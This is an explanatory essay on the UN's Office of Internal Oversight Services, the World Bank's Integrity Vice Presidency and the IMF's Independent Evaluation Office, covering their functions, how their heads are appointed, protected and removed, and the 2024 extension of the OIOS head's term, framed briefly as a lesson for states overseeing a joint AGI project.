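# Oversight offices of international organizations: the UN's OIOS, the World Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency and the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office

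## What are these oversight offices, and whom do they watch?

An oversight office audits, investigates or evaluates the organization it belongs to and has some protection from that organization's management. The United Nations has had the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) since 1994. The World Bank, which lends to governments for development projects, has the Integrity Vice Presidency, abbreviated INT after its earlier name, the Department of Institutional Integrity. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, or the Fund), which lends to countries in financial trouble and reviews their economic policies, has had an Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) since 2001.

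The record of these offices is relevant to how states might oversee a joint project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people do. States that funded and controlled such a project together could not see its daily work, and they would have to decide who should check its managers. Governments have already had to decide who checks managers at the UN, the Bank and the Fund, and whom those checkers answer to.

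### Why states want someone inside

Member states delegate the running of an international organization in steps. Governments send representatives to a governing body, which is the General Assembly at the UN and the Executive Board at the Bank and at the Fund. The governing body sets budgets and policies and leaves management to an executive head (the UN Secretary-General, the World Bank President or the IMF Managing Director). The executive head directs the staff, who buy supplies, run missions or pay out loans. The chain of delegation is longer at the Bank because the money goes on to borrowing governments and their contractors.

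Information travels back up the same steps, and everyone who passes it on has an interest in how it looks. For decades, the UN relied on internal checkers who had no independent standing. According to *United Nations* (1997), a study of OIOS by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the main checking units sat inside the Department of Administration and Management until 1993, and managers often disregarded them. The World Bank had even less internal oversight. Dick Thornburgh, a former US Attorney General whom the Bank had hired to review its anti-fraud work, told a Senate committee that for most of the Bank's first fifty years its culture discouraged even discussing fraud and corruption. He dated the change to the mid-1990s (*Testimony of Dick Thornburgh*, 2004).

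A government that distrusts what it is told has limited power to investigate for itself. GAO had no authority to audit the UN. OIOS staff gave its auditors interviews but refused them the working papers, the case files and any report that had not already gone to the Secretary-General and the Assembly, so GAO could not test whether the new office behaved independently. Almost thirty years later, the problem persists for American investigators who follow aid money into UN agencies, according to *Strengthening Oversight of U.S. Voluntary Contributions to the United Nations* (2026), from the inspector general's office for the US Agency for International Development. National courts are little help either because, as Thornburgh explained, they have no jurisdiction over the World Bank except in narrow circumstances.

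A dissatisfied government's remaining leverage is its money. Congress has capped US payments to the UN, withheld them or attached conditions to them, according to inspectors at the State Department OIG. That leverage is strong, but a government can't learn what managers are doing by withholding payments. An office whose staff can open the files can find out, but those staff are themselves employees of the organization. Much of the argument about these offices is about that drawback.

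### Audit, investigation and evaluation

The word "oversight" covers three kinds of work, which need different skills and upset different people.

Internal audit checks whether managers handle money, rules and risks properly. One of OIOS's 2026 audits covered rations management in the UN force in Lebanon and produced six "important" recommendations and no "critical" ones. Such audits end in advice to managers, whether or not anyone has done anything wrong.

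An investigation establishes whether a named person or firm broke the rules. The evidence must hold up when the accused contests it, and people can lose their jobs or contracts as a result. In fiscal year 2010, INT's cases covered 84 countries and 260 projects. The Bank debarred 45 firms, individuals and non-governmental organizations as a result, excluding them from contracts it finances (annual reports archive, World Bank *Integrity Vice Presidency* site).

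Evaluation judges whether a policy or programme worked and whether the decisions behind it were sound. OIOS plans to evaluate the digital transformation of peacekeeping operations in the year from July 2026, according to the Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Proposed budget of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2026). A programme can fail an evaluation even if its staff are honest and its accounts are perfect, and the embarrassment then falls on whoever chose it, which is sometimes the governing body.

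OIOS audits, investigates and evaluates. INT investigates but does not audit, since the Bank has a separate internal audit department. The IEO only evaluates.

### The UN's office: a condition of American money

The push for a UN inspector general came largely from Washington. US federal departments had had inspectors general since the 1970s, who audit and investigate their departments and report to Congress as well as to the department's head. The Clinton administration proposed the same model for the UN. The United States was paying a quarter of the UN's regular budget, and in 1994 Congress passed a law that, according to GAO, withheld certain funds until the President certified that the UN had an independent office for audits, investigations and inspections. *New Fiscal Lions At UN Headquarters*, an August 1994 opinion essay in the Christian Science Monitor that warmly favoured the new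 office, put the sum at $140 million in overdue payments. John Glenn, a US senator who had long campaigned for such an office, called it essential to restoring trust (Glenn (1994), in *Under Secretary General for Internal Oversight Services at the United Nations*).

Other governments were wary, and according to the essay, many suspected that Washington wanted another excuse not to pay its dues. But France was also asking for a UN legal procedure against corruption in the secretariat, and the UN's own fiscal oversight bodies had repeatedly called for a strong, independent office. American money explains the timing and some of the resentment, but people inside the UN also saw a clear need for the office.

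On 1 September 1993, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali opened an Office for Inspections and Investigations, which reported to him and was led by an Assistant Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Report of the Office of Inspections and Investigations, 1993-1994* (1994) covers its eleven months of work. The office had 99 posts, according to a July 1994 United Nations statement on the cost of replacing it. The General Assembly created OIOS by resolution 48/218 B of 29 July 1994. It gave OIOS the old office's functions and a head with the higher rank of Under-Secretary-General, a fixed term and protection against dismissal.

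Boutros-Ghali set out the working rules that September in a staff bulletin, *Establishment of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (United Nations, 1994). OIOS may start any audit, evaluation or investigation within its mandate without prior clearance, and nobody may forbid one. Its staff have a right to direct and prompt access to all records and premises, and to everyone who works under the UN's authority.

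OIOS covers the UN Secretariat, including peacekeeping missions, but not specialized agencies such as the World Health Organization, which have their own governing boards and oversight units. In 1997, GAO found that its role in the UN's funds and programmes varied. The UN Development Programme had its own auditors and used OIOS for investigations, while the UN High Commissioner for Refugees had no audit unit and relied on OIOS for both audits and investigations. Some member states objected at the time to the Secretary-General carrying out OIOS recommendations in those bodies without explicit direction from their boards.

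Formally, OIOS works for the Secretary-General. The General Assembly gave it "operational independence under the authority of the Secretary-General", and its stated purpose is to help him with his oversight duties. An audit report goes first to the manager concerned, who may respond. If the manager rejects a recommendation, the Secretary-General makes the final decision. Investigation results also go to him, and he decides whether to discipline anyone.

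The Secretary-General must pass the office's annual report, and its reports on the use of resources, to the Assembly as OIOS wrote them, though he may add comments. The annual report must list each recommendation he turned down, with his reasons, and each time someone refused the office information. OIOS's *How we work* now describes this as submitting reports directly to the Assembly. How much the Assembly sees this way depends on which reports OIOS chooses to send. By late 1997 it had sent 39 of its 162 reports, about a quarter, to the Secretary-General and the Assembly or its committees, and its head told GAO that he did not plan to change his criteria for choosing them.

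### The Bank's investigators: out from under the managers

The World Bank traces INT's creation to a 1996 speech in which its president, James Wolfensohn, spoke of the "cancer of corruption" at the annual meetings of the Bank and the Fund. Thornburgh credits Wolfensohn with being the first senior Bank official to admit openly that fraud and corruption were a major problem for the institution.

The Bank built its investigative system piecemeal. In early 1998 it set up an Investigations Unit with a handful of staff, most of them former US prosecutors, and paid outside law firms and auditors to do most of the investigating. A committee of senior Bank officials supervised the unit. None had experience of investigations, all were busy, and some were responsible, directly or indirectly, for parts of the Bank whose projects were under investigation. Thornburgh and his colleagues saw no sign that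 anyone had pressured the investigators, but thought the opportunity to do so was reason enough for reform.

In January 2000 they advised the Bank to merge the unit into a new independent department that would report directly to the President. That year GAO also recommended that the US Treasury work through the American member of the Bank's Board to push for a single, organizationally independent investigative unit. The new Department of Institutional Integrity, which combined the investigators with the Bank's ethics office, began work in April 2001. It got its first vice president in fiscal year 2008.

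In 2000, reporting directly to the President counted as a gain in independence because it freed the investigators from officials they might have to investigate. But Thornburgh's team also recommended that the Board give INT a mandate, so that its authority would not come from the President alone. The World Bank says INT now "reports directly to the President" and works under the oversight of the Audit Committee of the Executive Board.

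INT investigates fraud and corruption by vendors or officials in projects that the Bank supports, and significant fraud or corruption by the Bank's own staff. INT's staff cannot issue subpoenas, search premises or tap telephones, so they depend, as Thornburgh explained, on informants and cooperating witnesses. INT gathers the evidence, and two other bodies, the Office of Suspension and Debarment and the Sanctions Board, decide whether to exclude a firm or person from Bank-financed work.

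### The Fund's evaluators: judging policies

The IEO's founding terms of reference, which the office publishes, are gentler in tone. They ask the office to help the Fund develop a "learning culture", to make the Fund more credible to outsiders and to help the Executive Board govern and oversee it. The terms do not mention catching wrongdoers, and the office has no role in doing so.

The IEO examines specific policies, activities, themes and processes of the Fund. It does not review lending projects one by one, evaluate countries on a regular cycle or check the evaluations that Fund staff write of their own work. Under its *Evaluation Policy of the Independent Evaluation Office* (2025), an evaluation may look back on a finished policy, assess one at an early stage, or return to themes from earlier evaluations to see what has changed. Over the past decade, an evaluation has taken about 23 months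 and come with nine background papers on average; the office now aims for closer to 18 months.

The terms of reference further limit the IEO by stating that it "should avoid interfering with operational activities, including current programs". The 2025 policy acknowledges that this is hard to reconcile with the wish for timely findings. In practice, the evaluators consult Fund staff informally and set a cut-off date for the period under review. An office working on these terms would give states little warning of a bad decision while managers were still making it.

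The IEO reports to the Executive Board, not to the Managing Director, and is supposed to keep "arm's length" from the Board. It reports twice a year to the Board and to the International Monetary and Financial Committee, the group of finance ministers and central bank governors that advises the Fund. GAO noted in 1997 that internal oversight units usually report to executive heads, while external ones generally report to governing bodies. OIOS and INT fit that pattern. The IEO is part of the Fund but reports as an external body would, which makes it independent of management but dependent on the Board, which approves the policies the IEO evaluates.

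### Neighbouring bodies, and the offices side by side

Several other bodies do work that is easy to confuse with that of the oversight offices. An external auditor certifies an organization's accounts for its member states. At the UN this is the Board of Auditors, whose reports go for comment to the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), which advises the Assembly on the budget. Audit committees do not carry out audits. The UN's Independent Audit Advisory Committee examines OIOS's workplan and budget and advises the Assembly on them, and the Bank's Audit Committee is made up of members of its Board. The Bank's Inspection Panel hears complaints from people who believe a Bank-financed project has harmed them, and examines whether the Bank followed its own policies.

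The offices' sizes are harder to compare than their functions. The first 2026 budget proposal for OIOS had 292 posts from all funding sources (United Nations' *Internal oversight*). UN-wide cuts then led to a revised plan that removed 41 of the 264 posts funded by the regular budget and the peacekeeping account, which together pay for most of the office (Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Internal oversight*, 2025). That left 96 posts on the regular budget. The 2026/27 proposal for the peacekeeping account has 129 posts: 60 for audit, 56 for investigation, 9 for inspection and evaluation, and 4 for support.

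The Bank's description of INT gives no staff number, so the table shows a count of its work, from World Bank (2009).

| Office | Function | Reporting line | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OIOS (UN, 1994) | Internal audit, investigation, inspection and evaluation | Secretary-General, who passes reports on to the General Assembly | About 225 posts proposed on the regular budget and peacekeeping account, plus posts with other funding |
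| INT (World Bank, 2001) | Investigation of fraud and corruption in Bank-supported projects and among staff | President, under the oversight of the Board's Audit Committee | 243 investigations closed in fiscal year 2008 |
| IEO (IMF, 2001) | Evaluation only | Executive Board | "Relatively small" beside its peers, in its own words |

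## How is the head of each office chosen, protected and removed?

The head of an oversight office has to be able to displease the people she reports to. Whether she can do so safely depends partly on who appoints her, how long she serves, who can remove her and on what grounds, and where she may work next.

### The rules on paper

OIOS has the strictest written rules of the three offices. The General Assembly set them in the 1994 resolution that created the office, and the Secretary-General restated them when he proposed a new head in the United Nations' *Appointment of the Under-Secretary-General for Internal Oversight Services* (2010). The head must be an expert in accounting, auditing, financial analysis and investigations, management, law or public administration. The Secretary-General appoints the head after consulting member states, and the Assembly must approve the choice. The head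 serves a fixed five-year term "without possibility of renewal", and the Secretary-General may remove the head "only for cause and with the approval of the General Assembly".

The UN Secretary-General must consider competence and respect geographical rotation when choosing the head of OIOS. As a general rule, a senior UN post should not pass from one person to another of the same nationality, and no state or group of states should have a monopoly on such posts.

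The General Assembly can refuse a candidate to head OIOS but does not pick one. In July 2010 the Secretary-General sent it a single name, Carman Lapointe of Canada, and wrote that he trusted it would approve. The United Nations' *Appointments to fill vacancies in subsidiary organs and other appointments* (2000), which put forward Dileep Nair of Singapore, took the same form. Governments probably have most influence during the consultations before a candidate is named. The rules on the post set no procedure for those consultations.

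In the year to July 2016, the Independent Audit Advisory Committee recommended that the Secretary-General consult it when choosing the head of OIOS, to make sure that candidates had relevant experience of leading audit, evaluation and investigation work, according to the United Nations' *Activities of the Independent Audit Advisory Committee*. Four years later, the committee still had no formal role in appointing or removing the OIOS head, according to a study of investigations by the Joint Inspection Unit (2020), whose inspectors review the whole UN system.

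The UN has no formal procedure for handling allegations against the head of OIOS, according to the same study, which weakens the protection of being removable only for cause. The Secretary-General would decide whether to open an investigation, choose the investigators and receive their report. A Secretary-General with a grievance could therefore build a case on his own authority, and the main check on him is that he would then have to persuade the Assembly.

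Under the *Terms of Reference* of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, the Executive Board appoints the Director for six years. It cannot renew the appointment but may extend it by up to one year in exceptional circumstances. The Director is an official of the Fund but not a member of its staff, and cannot join or rejoin the regular staff afterwards. The IMF explained in an early annual report on the office that management may offer a view during the selection but does not make the choice.

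The IEO Director has little protection against removal. The appointment "may be terminated at any time with the approval of the Executive Board", and the Board does not have to give a reason. The terms also require the Director to exercise independent judgement and to take account of the Board's reactions to the office's reports. A Director can do both as long as those reactions concern the quality of the work, but the terms do not include that limit.

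The Board originally appointed the Director for four years and could grant a second term of up to three. The maximum was therefore seven years, the same as it is now with the one-year extension. Since the change, the Board no longer has to decide after four years of evaluations whether to reappoint the Director.

The World Bank's President appoints the head of INT, who is one of the Bank's vice presidents. The Bank does not appear to publish a fixed term for the post, grounds for removal or any bar on later work at the Bank. The head may have protections in a contract, but any such protections are not public. On the public record, the head of INT depends on the President far more than the head of OIOS depends on the Secretary-General.

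The Bank has much stricter rules for its Inspection Panel, which handles complaints. The Panel's 1993 resolution gives members a five-year non-renewable term. Only the Executive Directors, who make up the Bank's Board, can remove a member, and only for cause. Board officials, staff and consultants must wait two years after leaving the Bank before they can serve on the Panel, and Panel members may never join the Bank's staff afterwards. When outside reviewers examined the Bank's accountability bodies, people inside and outside the Bank overwhelmingly told them that the non-renewable term was the most important support for the Panel's independence. These opinions do not measure how members behaved.

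The reviewers did find a gap in the rules for the Panel's Executive Secretary, who plays a large part in assessing complaints and carrying out investigations. The President assigned a staff member to the post after consulting the Executive Directors, and nothing in the resolution stopped the Secretary from returning directly to a job at the Bank. The reviewers recommended a cooling-off period before a Secretary could take such a job.

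| Body | Who appoints | Term | Removal | Later work in the organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OIOS | Secretary-General, with the Assembly's approval | Five years, non-renewable | By the Secretary-General, for cause, with the Assembly's approval | No stated bar |
| IEO | Executive Board | Six years, non-renewable; up to one extra year in exceptional circumstances | At any time, with the Board's approval | No regular staff post |
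| INT | President | Apparently unpublished | Apparently unpublished | Apparently unpublished |
| Inspection Panel | A selection committee, which the President sets up in consultation with the Executive Directors, leads the search | Five years, non-renewable | By the Executive Directors, for cause | No staff post, for life |

### What a critical report costs its author

Much of the argument for a non-renewable term rests on a calculation that the head of an office might make before signing a critical report. The numbers here are invented.

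Suppose the head of an oversight office can serve a second five-year term, which she values at five years' pay. The people who decide on renewal will dislike her report, and she expects it to cut her chance of a second term from, say, 80 per cent to 50. Her expected loss is 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 years' pay. This can influence her even if nobody threatens her. Without falsifying anything, she can soften a summary or choose a safer subject next year, and no outsider would know.

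The second term is worth five years' pay to her only if she would otherwise have no job. If another employer would pay her 80 per cent as much, the second term is worth only one year's pay more than that job, and the report costs her 0.3 years' pay. The pressure is greatest on people with poor job prospects elsewhere.

The effect of renewal also depends on who decides it. If the organization's executive head decides, a report that embarrasses management counts against the oversight head who wrote it. A governing body that wants to hear about waste might instead reward her for it. The head of the IEO could not rely on such a reward, because the IMF's Board would decide on renewal and also approves the policies that the office evaluates.

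A non-renewable term removes the expected loss of 1.5 years' pay, since the head of the office has no second term to lose. But she still needs a next job. If she hopes for one worth four years' pay, and the report lowers her chance of getting it by 20 percentage points, her expected loss is 0.20 × 4 = 0.8 years' pay, so more than half of the original pressure remains.

A post-employment bar removes that remainder if the job she wants is in the same organization. An IEO Director cannot take a staff post at the Fund, so she cannot earn one by writing kind evaluations. If the job she wants is in a national finance ministry or at another international organization, the bar has no effect and the 0.8 remains. The IEO's bar also mentions only the "regular staff", which seems to exclude consultancy work. A bar wide enough to cover all these employers would leave few qualified people willing to take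 the post.

Removal rules affect the same calculation. If a Director has three years left to serve and a report raises the chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 years' pay. The change in the odds may well be smaller than for a renewable term, because a board must visibly decide to dismiss someone but can simply let a renewable term lapse. Requiring cause for dismissal should reduce the expected loss further, since the board must then point to misconduct or something similar.

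The sum leaves out professional pride, a good name among other auditors and plain honesty, all of which can outweigh a year's pay.

### The case against non-renewable terms

The prospect of renewal also gives the head a reason to do the job well. If idleness would also have cut her chance of a second term by 30 percentage points, then by the same arithmetic abolishing renewal removes a penalty of 1.5 years' pay for idleness along with the penalty for candour. The governing body then has no ordinary way to reward good work and, short of removal, no ordinary way to punish bad work.

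Several UN organizations raised other objections to non-renewable terms in 2017. The Joint Inspection Unit had favoured such terms for heads of internal audit. Its review, *State of the internal audit function in the United Nations system* (Sukayri and Terzi, 2016), had also recommended that executive heads consult governing bodies and involve oversight committees when hiring or dismissing them. In comments that the Secretary-General passed to the Assembly (United Nations, 2017), the organizations warned that heads who cannot be reappointed may concentrate on their next job. The post might attract people near the end of their careers and deter private-sector auditors, who have portable skills and would see no future in it. Reforming an audit department also takes several years, so a new head might have to leave soon after becoming effective. Some of the organizations preferred a five-year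 mandate, renewable once.

They were also wary of giving governments a say in the choice, because of the risk of "politicizing the choice of a technical position". The auditors check these same organizations, some of which argued in the same document that executive heads should make the decisions about oversight offices. The organizations clearly have an interest in the outcome, but their objections deserve an answer on their merits.

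The complaint about late careers is the weakest. Someone who will retire after the post has no next job to protect, so the 0.8 in the example no longer applies, and an organization might reasonably prefer such a candidate. The complaint about slow reform is stronger, but a longer single term would address it as well as a second term would. On this point, the IEO's six-year term is better than OIOS's five-year term.

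People interviewed for the Joint Inspection Unit's 2020 study also said that good candidates may prefer long-term employment, that outsiders must first learn how the UN works, and that regular turnover costs money. The shorter the term, the more likely a head is to start looking for work halfway through it or to leave early. In the last year of any fixed term, managers who dislike a recommendation can wait for the next head. The inspector who led the study still judged that the gain in independence outweighs these drawbacks. If an organization insists on allowing one renewal, the inspector wanted the governing body to approve it and an independent audit committee to advise on it, which would keep the executive head from deciding alone.

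### Staff who may want to go back

Staff help write the reports, and they, like the head, can weigh how a report might affect their careers. At the IEO, the Director selects the staff, most of whom must come from outside the Fund, and nobody else may direct their work. The Director must give the Board two weeks' notice before appointing, promoting or dismissing anyone at managerial level, but does not need its permission.

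Evaluators and managers start with appointments of up to four years, which the Director can extend to a total of 12. A thirteenth year is possible in exceptional circumstances, after consultation with the Board's Evaluation Committee. In the office's early years the limit was six years. No extension may run more than two years past the end of the Director's tenure, which lets a new Director build a team.

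Economists who join the IEO from the Fund's staff have a right to return to their old job or an equivalent one if they stay no more than six years, and some can keep a promotion from the IEO when they return. Their old department cannot refuse them unless the IEO's Director dismissed them for misconduct or poor performance, in which case the Managing Director or the head of human resources decides. Without this right, few insiders might be willing to join, and the office needs people who know how the Fund works. But the right does not protect an evaluator's next promotion once she is back in her old department, where colleagues may remember what she wrote.

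Managers whom the IEO hires from outside must wait 12 months before they can join the Fund's staff. Evaluators hired from outside must first serve at least three years at the IEO, and they face a cooling-off period only if they stay more than six years. An outside evaluator can therefore assess the Fund's policies for four years and then take a job there immediately, which the Director cannot do.

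At the UN, the head of OIOS can appoint staff up to the D-1 grade, a director-level rank, but only to serve within OIOS. An auditor who wants to move to another UN department presumably has to be hired by managers her office audits. Earlier inspectors had seen managers interfere in the selection of audit staff at UN organizations, but by 2020 the oversight officials and committee members the Joint Inspection Unit interviewed had no major concerns about management's role in recruitment.

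### How common these protections are

Since 2006 the Unit's inspectors have recommended that heads of oversight serve a single term of five to seven years and then take no other job in the same organization. They repeated this advice in reports from 2010, 2011, 2016 and 2018. The 2020 study covered all 28 organizations that take part in the Unit's work, several of which rely on OIOS or have no oversight office of their own.

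Term limits had spread by then. The study counts twelve organizations with limits, though it names only ten, and most of the limits were five years. Eight organizations had none, including the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization. Only five ruled out renewal: the UN Secretariat, the refugee agency UNHCR, the cultural organization UNESCO, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's ban on renewal resulted partly from a general rule that no staff member may serve longer than seven years.

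Eight organizations had written rules barring later employment, but only UNHCR, UNESCO and WIPO combined such a bar with a non-renewable term, where it would have mattered most. OIOS is not among them. The Assembly's resolution does not mention later jobs in the Secretariat, and the inspector assumed that a former head would not be considered for one. That assumption may hold for decades, but a head who is weighing up a report cannot be sure of it, and neither can the managers she might hope to please.

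In seven organizations, including the UN Secretariat, the governing body had to approve the appointment. Rules on dismissal were broadly similar, though UNHCR had to consult its governing body only before dismissing its head of oversight, and the IAEA only before appointing one. WIPO was the only organization in the study with all three protections: approval by the governing body, a non-renewable term and a bar on later employment. Its audit committee also had to endorse both the appointment and any dismissal. The inspector asked governing bodies to write these protections into their oversight charters by the end of 2021.

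The study counts rules but does not test whether better-protected heads wrote tougher reports, so its support for these terms depends on reasoning about incentives.

### Why the rules differ

In *The Spread of Bureaucratic Oversight Mechanisms across Intergovernmental Organizations*, the political scientist Alexandru Grigorescu (2010) asked why so many organizations had recently set up oversight offices and policies. He started from principal-agent theory, in which people (the principals) delegate work to others (the agents) who know more about it than they do. In this theory, member states create oversight because they cannot see what the staff are doing. He added two other explanations, that democratic norms were growing stronger and that organizations were copying each other's arrangements.

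He tested all three on more than 70 organizations. Principal-agent theory and democratic norms helped explain which organizations had oversight mechanisms, and copying helped explain when they adopted them. The practice spread through formal connections between organizations, according to the summary of his finding in E-International Relations' *Diffusion Across International Organizations*. Monfardini and von Maravic (2019), in *Too big to be accountable*, reached a compatible view after studying documents and interviews from six organizations, including the UN, the Bank and the Fund. They traced the audit reforms since the 1990s to new ideas about public management and to a loose coalition of citizens, campaign groups and politicians, most notably in North America.

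An organization that sets up an oversight office because similar organizations have one may not give it the same protections. In an earlier article, *Horizontal Accountability in Intergovernmental Organizations* (2008), Grigorescu argued that many oversight offices lacked independence from the top administrators they were supposed to watch. He attributed much of this to the imperfect domestic model that negotiators started from. He also found that states and the organizations' own officials then deliberately weakened the offices further. The renewable term in the IEO's first rules was a weakness of this kind, whether or not it was intentional, and the IMF later removed it.

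## Have the fixed terms and member-state approval held in practice?

OIOS is the only one of the three offices whose head serves a fixed non-renewable term and needs the approval of all the member states. Four of its six heads served the full five-year term. Heidi Mendoza of the Philippines left about a year early. Fatoumata Ndiaye of Senegal is now in her seventh year, because in 2024 the Secretary-General asked the General Assembly to make an exception for her.

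| Head of OIOS | Nationality | Start | Planned end | Actual end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Theodor Paschke | Germany | 1994 | 1999 | 1999 |
| Dileep Nair | Singapore | April 2000 | April 2005 | April 2005 |
| Inga-Britt Ahlenius | Sweden | July 2005 | July 2010 | July 2010 |
| Carman Lapointe | Canada | September 2010 | September 2015 | September 2015 |
| Heidi Mendoza | Philippines | Approved October 2015 | Late 2020 | October 2019 |
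| Fatoumata Ndiaye | Senegal | 25 October 2019 | 24 October 2024 | Extended to 24 October 2026 |

### Gaps between heads, and an early departure

The handovers have often been late. Nair's term ended in April 2005 and Ahlenius began that July. She left in July 2010, after a dispute with the Secretary-General, and Lapointe began that September. Lapointe's five-year term ended in September 2015, and the Assembly approved Mendoza in October. These gaps total only about six months since 2000. But with fixed terms, the date of the next vacancy is known five years ahead, so a gap usually means that the Secretary-General nominated someone late or that consultations with governments took too long.

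A gap between heads matters because the stand-in lacks the protections of the post. The Assembly has not approved the stand-in, and the rule against removal without cause covers only the Under-Secretary-General. A stand-in who wants the permanent job also needs the Secretary-General's nomination. Letting the outgoing head stay until a successor arrives would close the gap, but it would also let a Secretary-General keep a head he liked by delaying the replacement.

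Mendoza's departure a year early is harder to interpret. When the Assembly approved her successor, the Secretary-General thanked Mendoza for her "dedicated service" in a statement reproduced on the United Nations' *Fatoumata Ndiaye* page, but did not explain why she was leaving. Nothing in the statement suggests a quarrel, and she may have left for ordinary reasons. Still, the rule on removal protects a head only if she refuses to go. A Secretary-General who persuaded a head to resign would not need to show cause or ask the Assembly for approval, and from outside the departure would look like any other resignation.

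### The two-year extension

On 5 August 2024, eleven weeks before Ndiaye's term was due to end, Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Assembly to extend it by two years "notwithstanding" the 1994 resolution that forbids renewal (United Nations, *Extension of the appointment of the Under-Secretary-General for Internal Oversight Services*, 2024).

Guterres based his argument on a delayed review. The Assembly examines OIOS's mandate every five years, and the next examination was due at the session that opened in September 2024. To prepare for it, Ndiaye had commissioned outside assessments of each of the office's functions. A final review would then draw these together for the Secretary-General's report to the Assembly, which he had planned to deliver in the second half of 2024. But the ACABQ, the Assembly's budget advisers, had recommended carrying out the reviews one after another instead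 of all at once, and the Assembly had agreed. The report would now arrive later in the session or in the second half of 2025. Guterres wanted Ndiaye to stay to carry out the reviewers' recommendations and provide "strategic continuity", in the English version of the United Nations note.

This explains a delay but does not fully explain the request. The Assembly had accepted the ACABQ's advice at its seventy-fifth session, which ended in September 2021, so the Secretariat had about three years to see that the review might overrun Ndiaye's term. The extension was also longer than the delay. If the report came out in late 2025, she would have about a year left to act on it, whereas a successor who took over in October 2024 would have had four. But the successor would have known the office less well and inherited reviews that someone else had commissioned.

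The timing also meant that if the Assembly had refused the extension, the post would probably have been left vacant again, perhaps for a long time. When the UN recruited for the same post in 2026, it set the application deadline at 28 July, almost three months before the vacancy. On that timetable, recruitment in 2024 would already have been under way by the date of Guterres's note.

Ndiaye presented OIOS's annual report on 8 October 2024, sixteen days before her original term ended, to the Assembly's Fifth Committee, in which all member states discuss budgets and administration. Uganda's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for governments and the Secretariat to apply the 1994 resolution "fully, unselectively and effectively" and "without exceptions". The extension of Ndiaye's term was an exception to that resolution, but he was talking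 about the office's operational independence and did not mention her term, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 2nd meeting* (2024). Switzerland's delegate said that the office needed "real and perceived independence", and Russia's asked for full independence, but neither mentioned the extension.

The Assembly evidently agreed to it, because its audit committee met Ndiaye as head of OIOS in December 2024 (United Nations, *Independent Audit Advisory Committee Holds Sixty-Eighth Session, 3-6 December*) and again in February 2025 (United Nations, *Independent Audit Advisory Committee Holds Sixty-Ninth Session, 17-19 February*).

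### The Assembly restates its rule

In April 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/282 on OIOS, *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolutions* (2025). It has two operative paragraphs. In one, the Assembly reiterates the five-year non-renewable term and asks the Secretary-General to "continue to ensure" that he fully applies the 1994 resolution "in future appointments". In the other, it schedules the next review of OIOS for its eighty-fourth session, which begins in 2029.

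The words "in future appointments" leave Ndiaye's extension in place while discouraging another. The Assembly did not criticize the Secretary-General, and "continue" politely implies that he had been applying the rule all along. Sweden's representative coordinated informal consultations on the text, which the Fifth Committee adopted without a vote on 28 March, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the committee's work. Every government, including any that had favoured the extension, was therefore willing to accept a restatement of the rule.

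The text has surprisingly little substance for a five-yearly review, given that the review was the reason for keeping Ndiaye. The Assembly cited no findings about OIOS and asked for no changes to the office. Poor negotiations may be part of the reason. The Fifth Committee had met for five weeks, and several delegations complained at the end that it had achieved little. The American representative regretted the lack of action on the annual review of OIOS, and the British representative said that a single delegation had blocked agreement on some issues, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Concludes Resumed Session amidst Concerns Over Working Methods, Meagre Results* (2025).

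### A harmless bridge or a bad precedent?

There is a good case that the extension did little harm. Guterres requested it in a public document that gave reasons and an end date, and he needed the consent of the Assembly, which had written the rule. Ndiaye's seven years are no longer than the maximum for an IEO Director. No evidence has emerged that she softened a report to obtain the extra time. In the year before the extension, managers accepted all but four of the 706 recommendations that OIOS made outside peacekeeping, but that could mean the advice was good or that it was undemanding.

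The main objection is that the Secretary-General, who is himself subject to OIOS oversight, proposed that Ndiaye keep her job. In his note he praised her for greatly improving the office's coverage of major risks and for leading it ably through an unprecedented rise in reports of misconduct. The praise may be fully deserved, but the note does not mention any advice from the Independent Audit Advisory Committee, which follows OIOS's work closely and could have judged the need for continuity more independently.

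In the earlier example, a critical report cost its author 1.5 years' pay when a second five-year term was at stake. If a two-year extension were at stake instead, the same fall in the odds would cost her 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 years' pay. For later heads, the possibility of an extension could therefore bring back two-fifths of the pressure that the non-renewable term removes.

That figure assumes that the head thinks an extension is likely. If she puts the chance at one in ten, a report that eliminates it costs her only 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 years' expected pay. Before 2024 a new head of OIOS had little reason to expect any extension. Later heads know that one is possible, but the Assembly has since restated the rule in Resolution 79/282, which probably helps by lowering their expectations. The resolution can't rule out another extension, because the Assembly can waive it, and a future Secretary-General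 could again ask late, when the alternative is a vacancy.

On balance, the extension looks like a modest breach with a plausible excuse. It would have been easier to defend if the audit committee had proposed it, or if it had lasted only until the review was complete. Ndiaye's original term ended just as the Assembly's five-year review began, which created the argument for keeping her. The extension had the useful side effect of changing that timing. If her successor starts on time in October 2026, the 2029 review will fall in the middle of the new term, so the same argument will not apply.

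### What the Assembly's approval amounts to

In practice, the Secretary-General's nominees for head of OIOS are appointed. Ndiaye in 2019, and Nair and Lapointe before her, were each the only name before the Assembly, and all three took office. Guterres consulted the chairs of the regional groups of member states before nominating Ndiaye, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Nominates Fatoumata Ndiaye of Senegal Under-Secretary-General for Internal Oversight Services*. The Assembly then approved her without a vote (Trend's *UN General Assembly approves appointment of new head of UN internal oversight* (2019)).

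An approval without a vote can mean that consultations had already removed any objections, or that few governments cared much. Ndiaye was well qualified. She had directed OIOS's internal audit division and then led internal audit and investigations at the UN children's fund, UNICEF, before becoming a deputy executive director there in charge of management. Her career also shows how easily people in the UN system move between auditing managers and working as managers. Limits on what a head may do after leaving office, where they exist, do not cover these moves, because Ndiaye made them before she became head.

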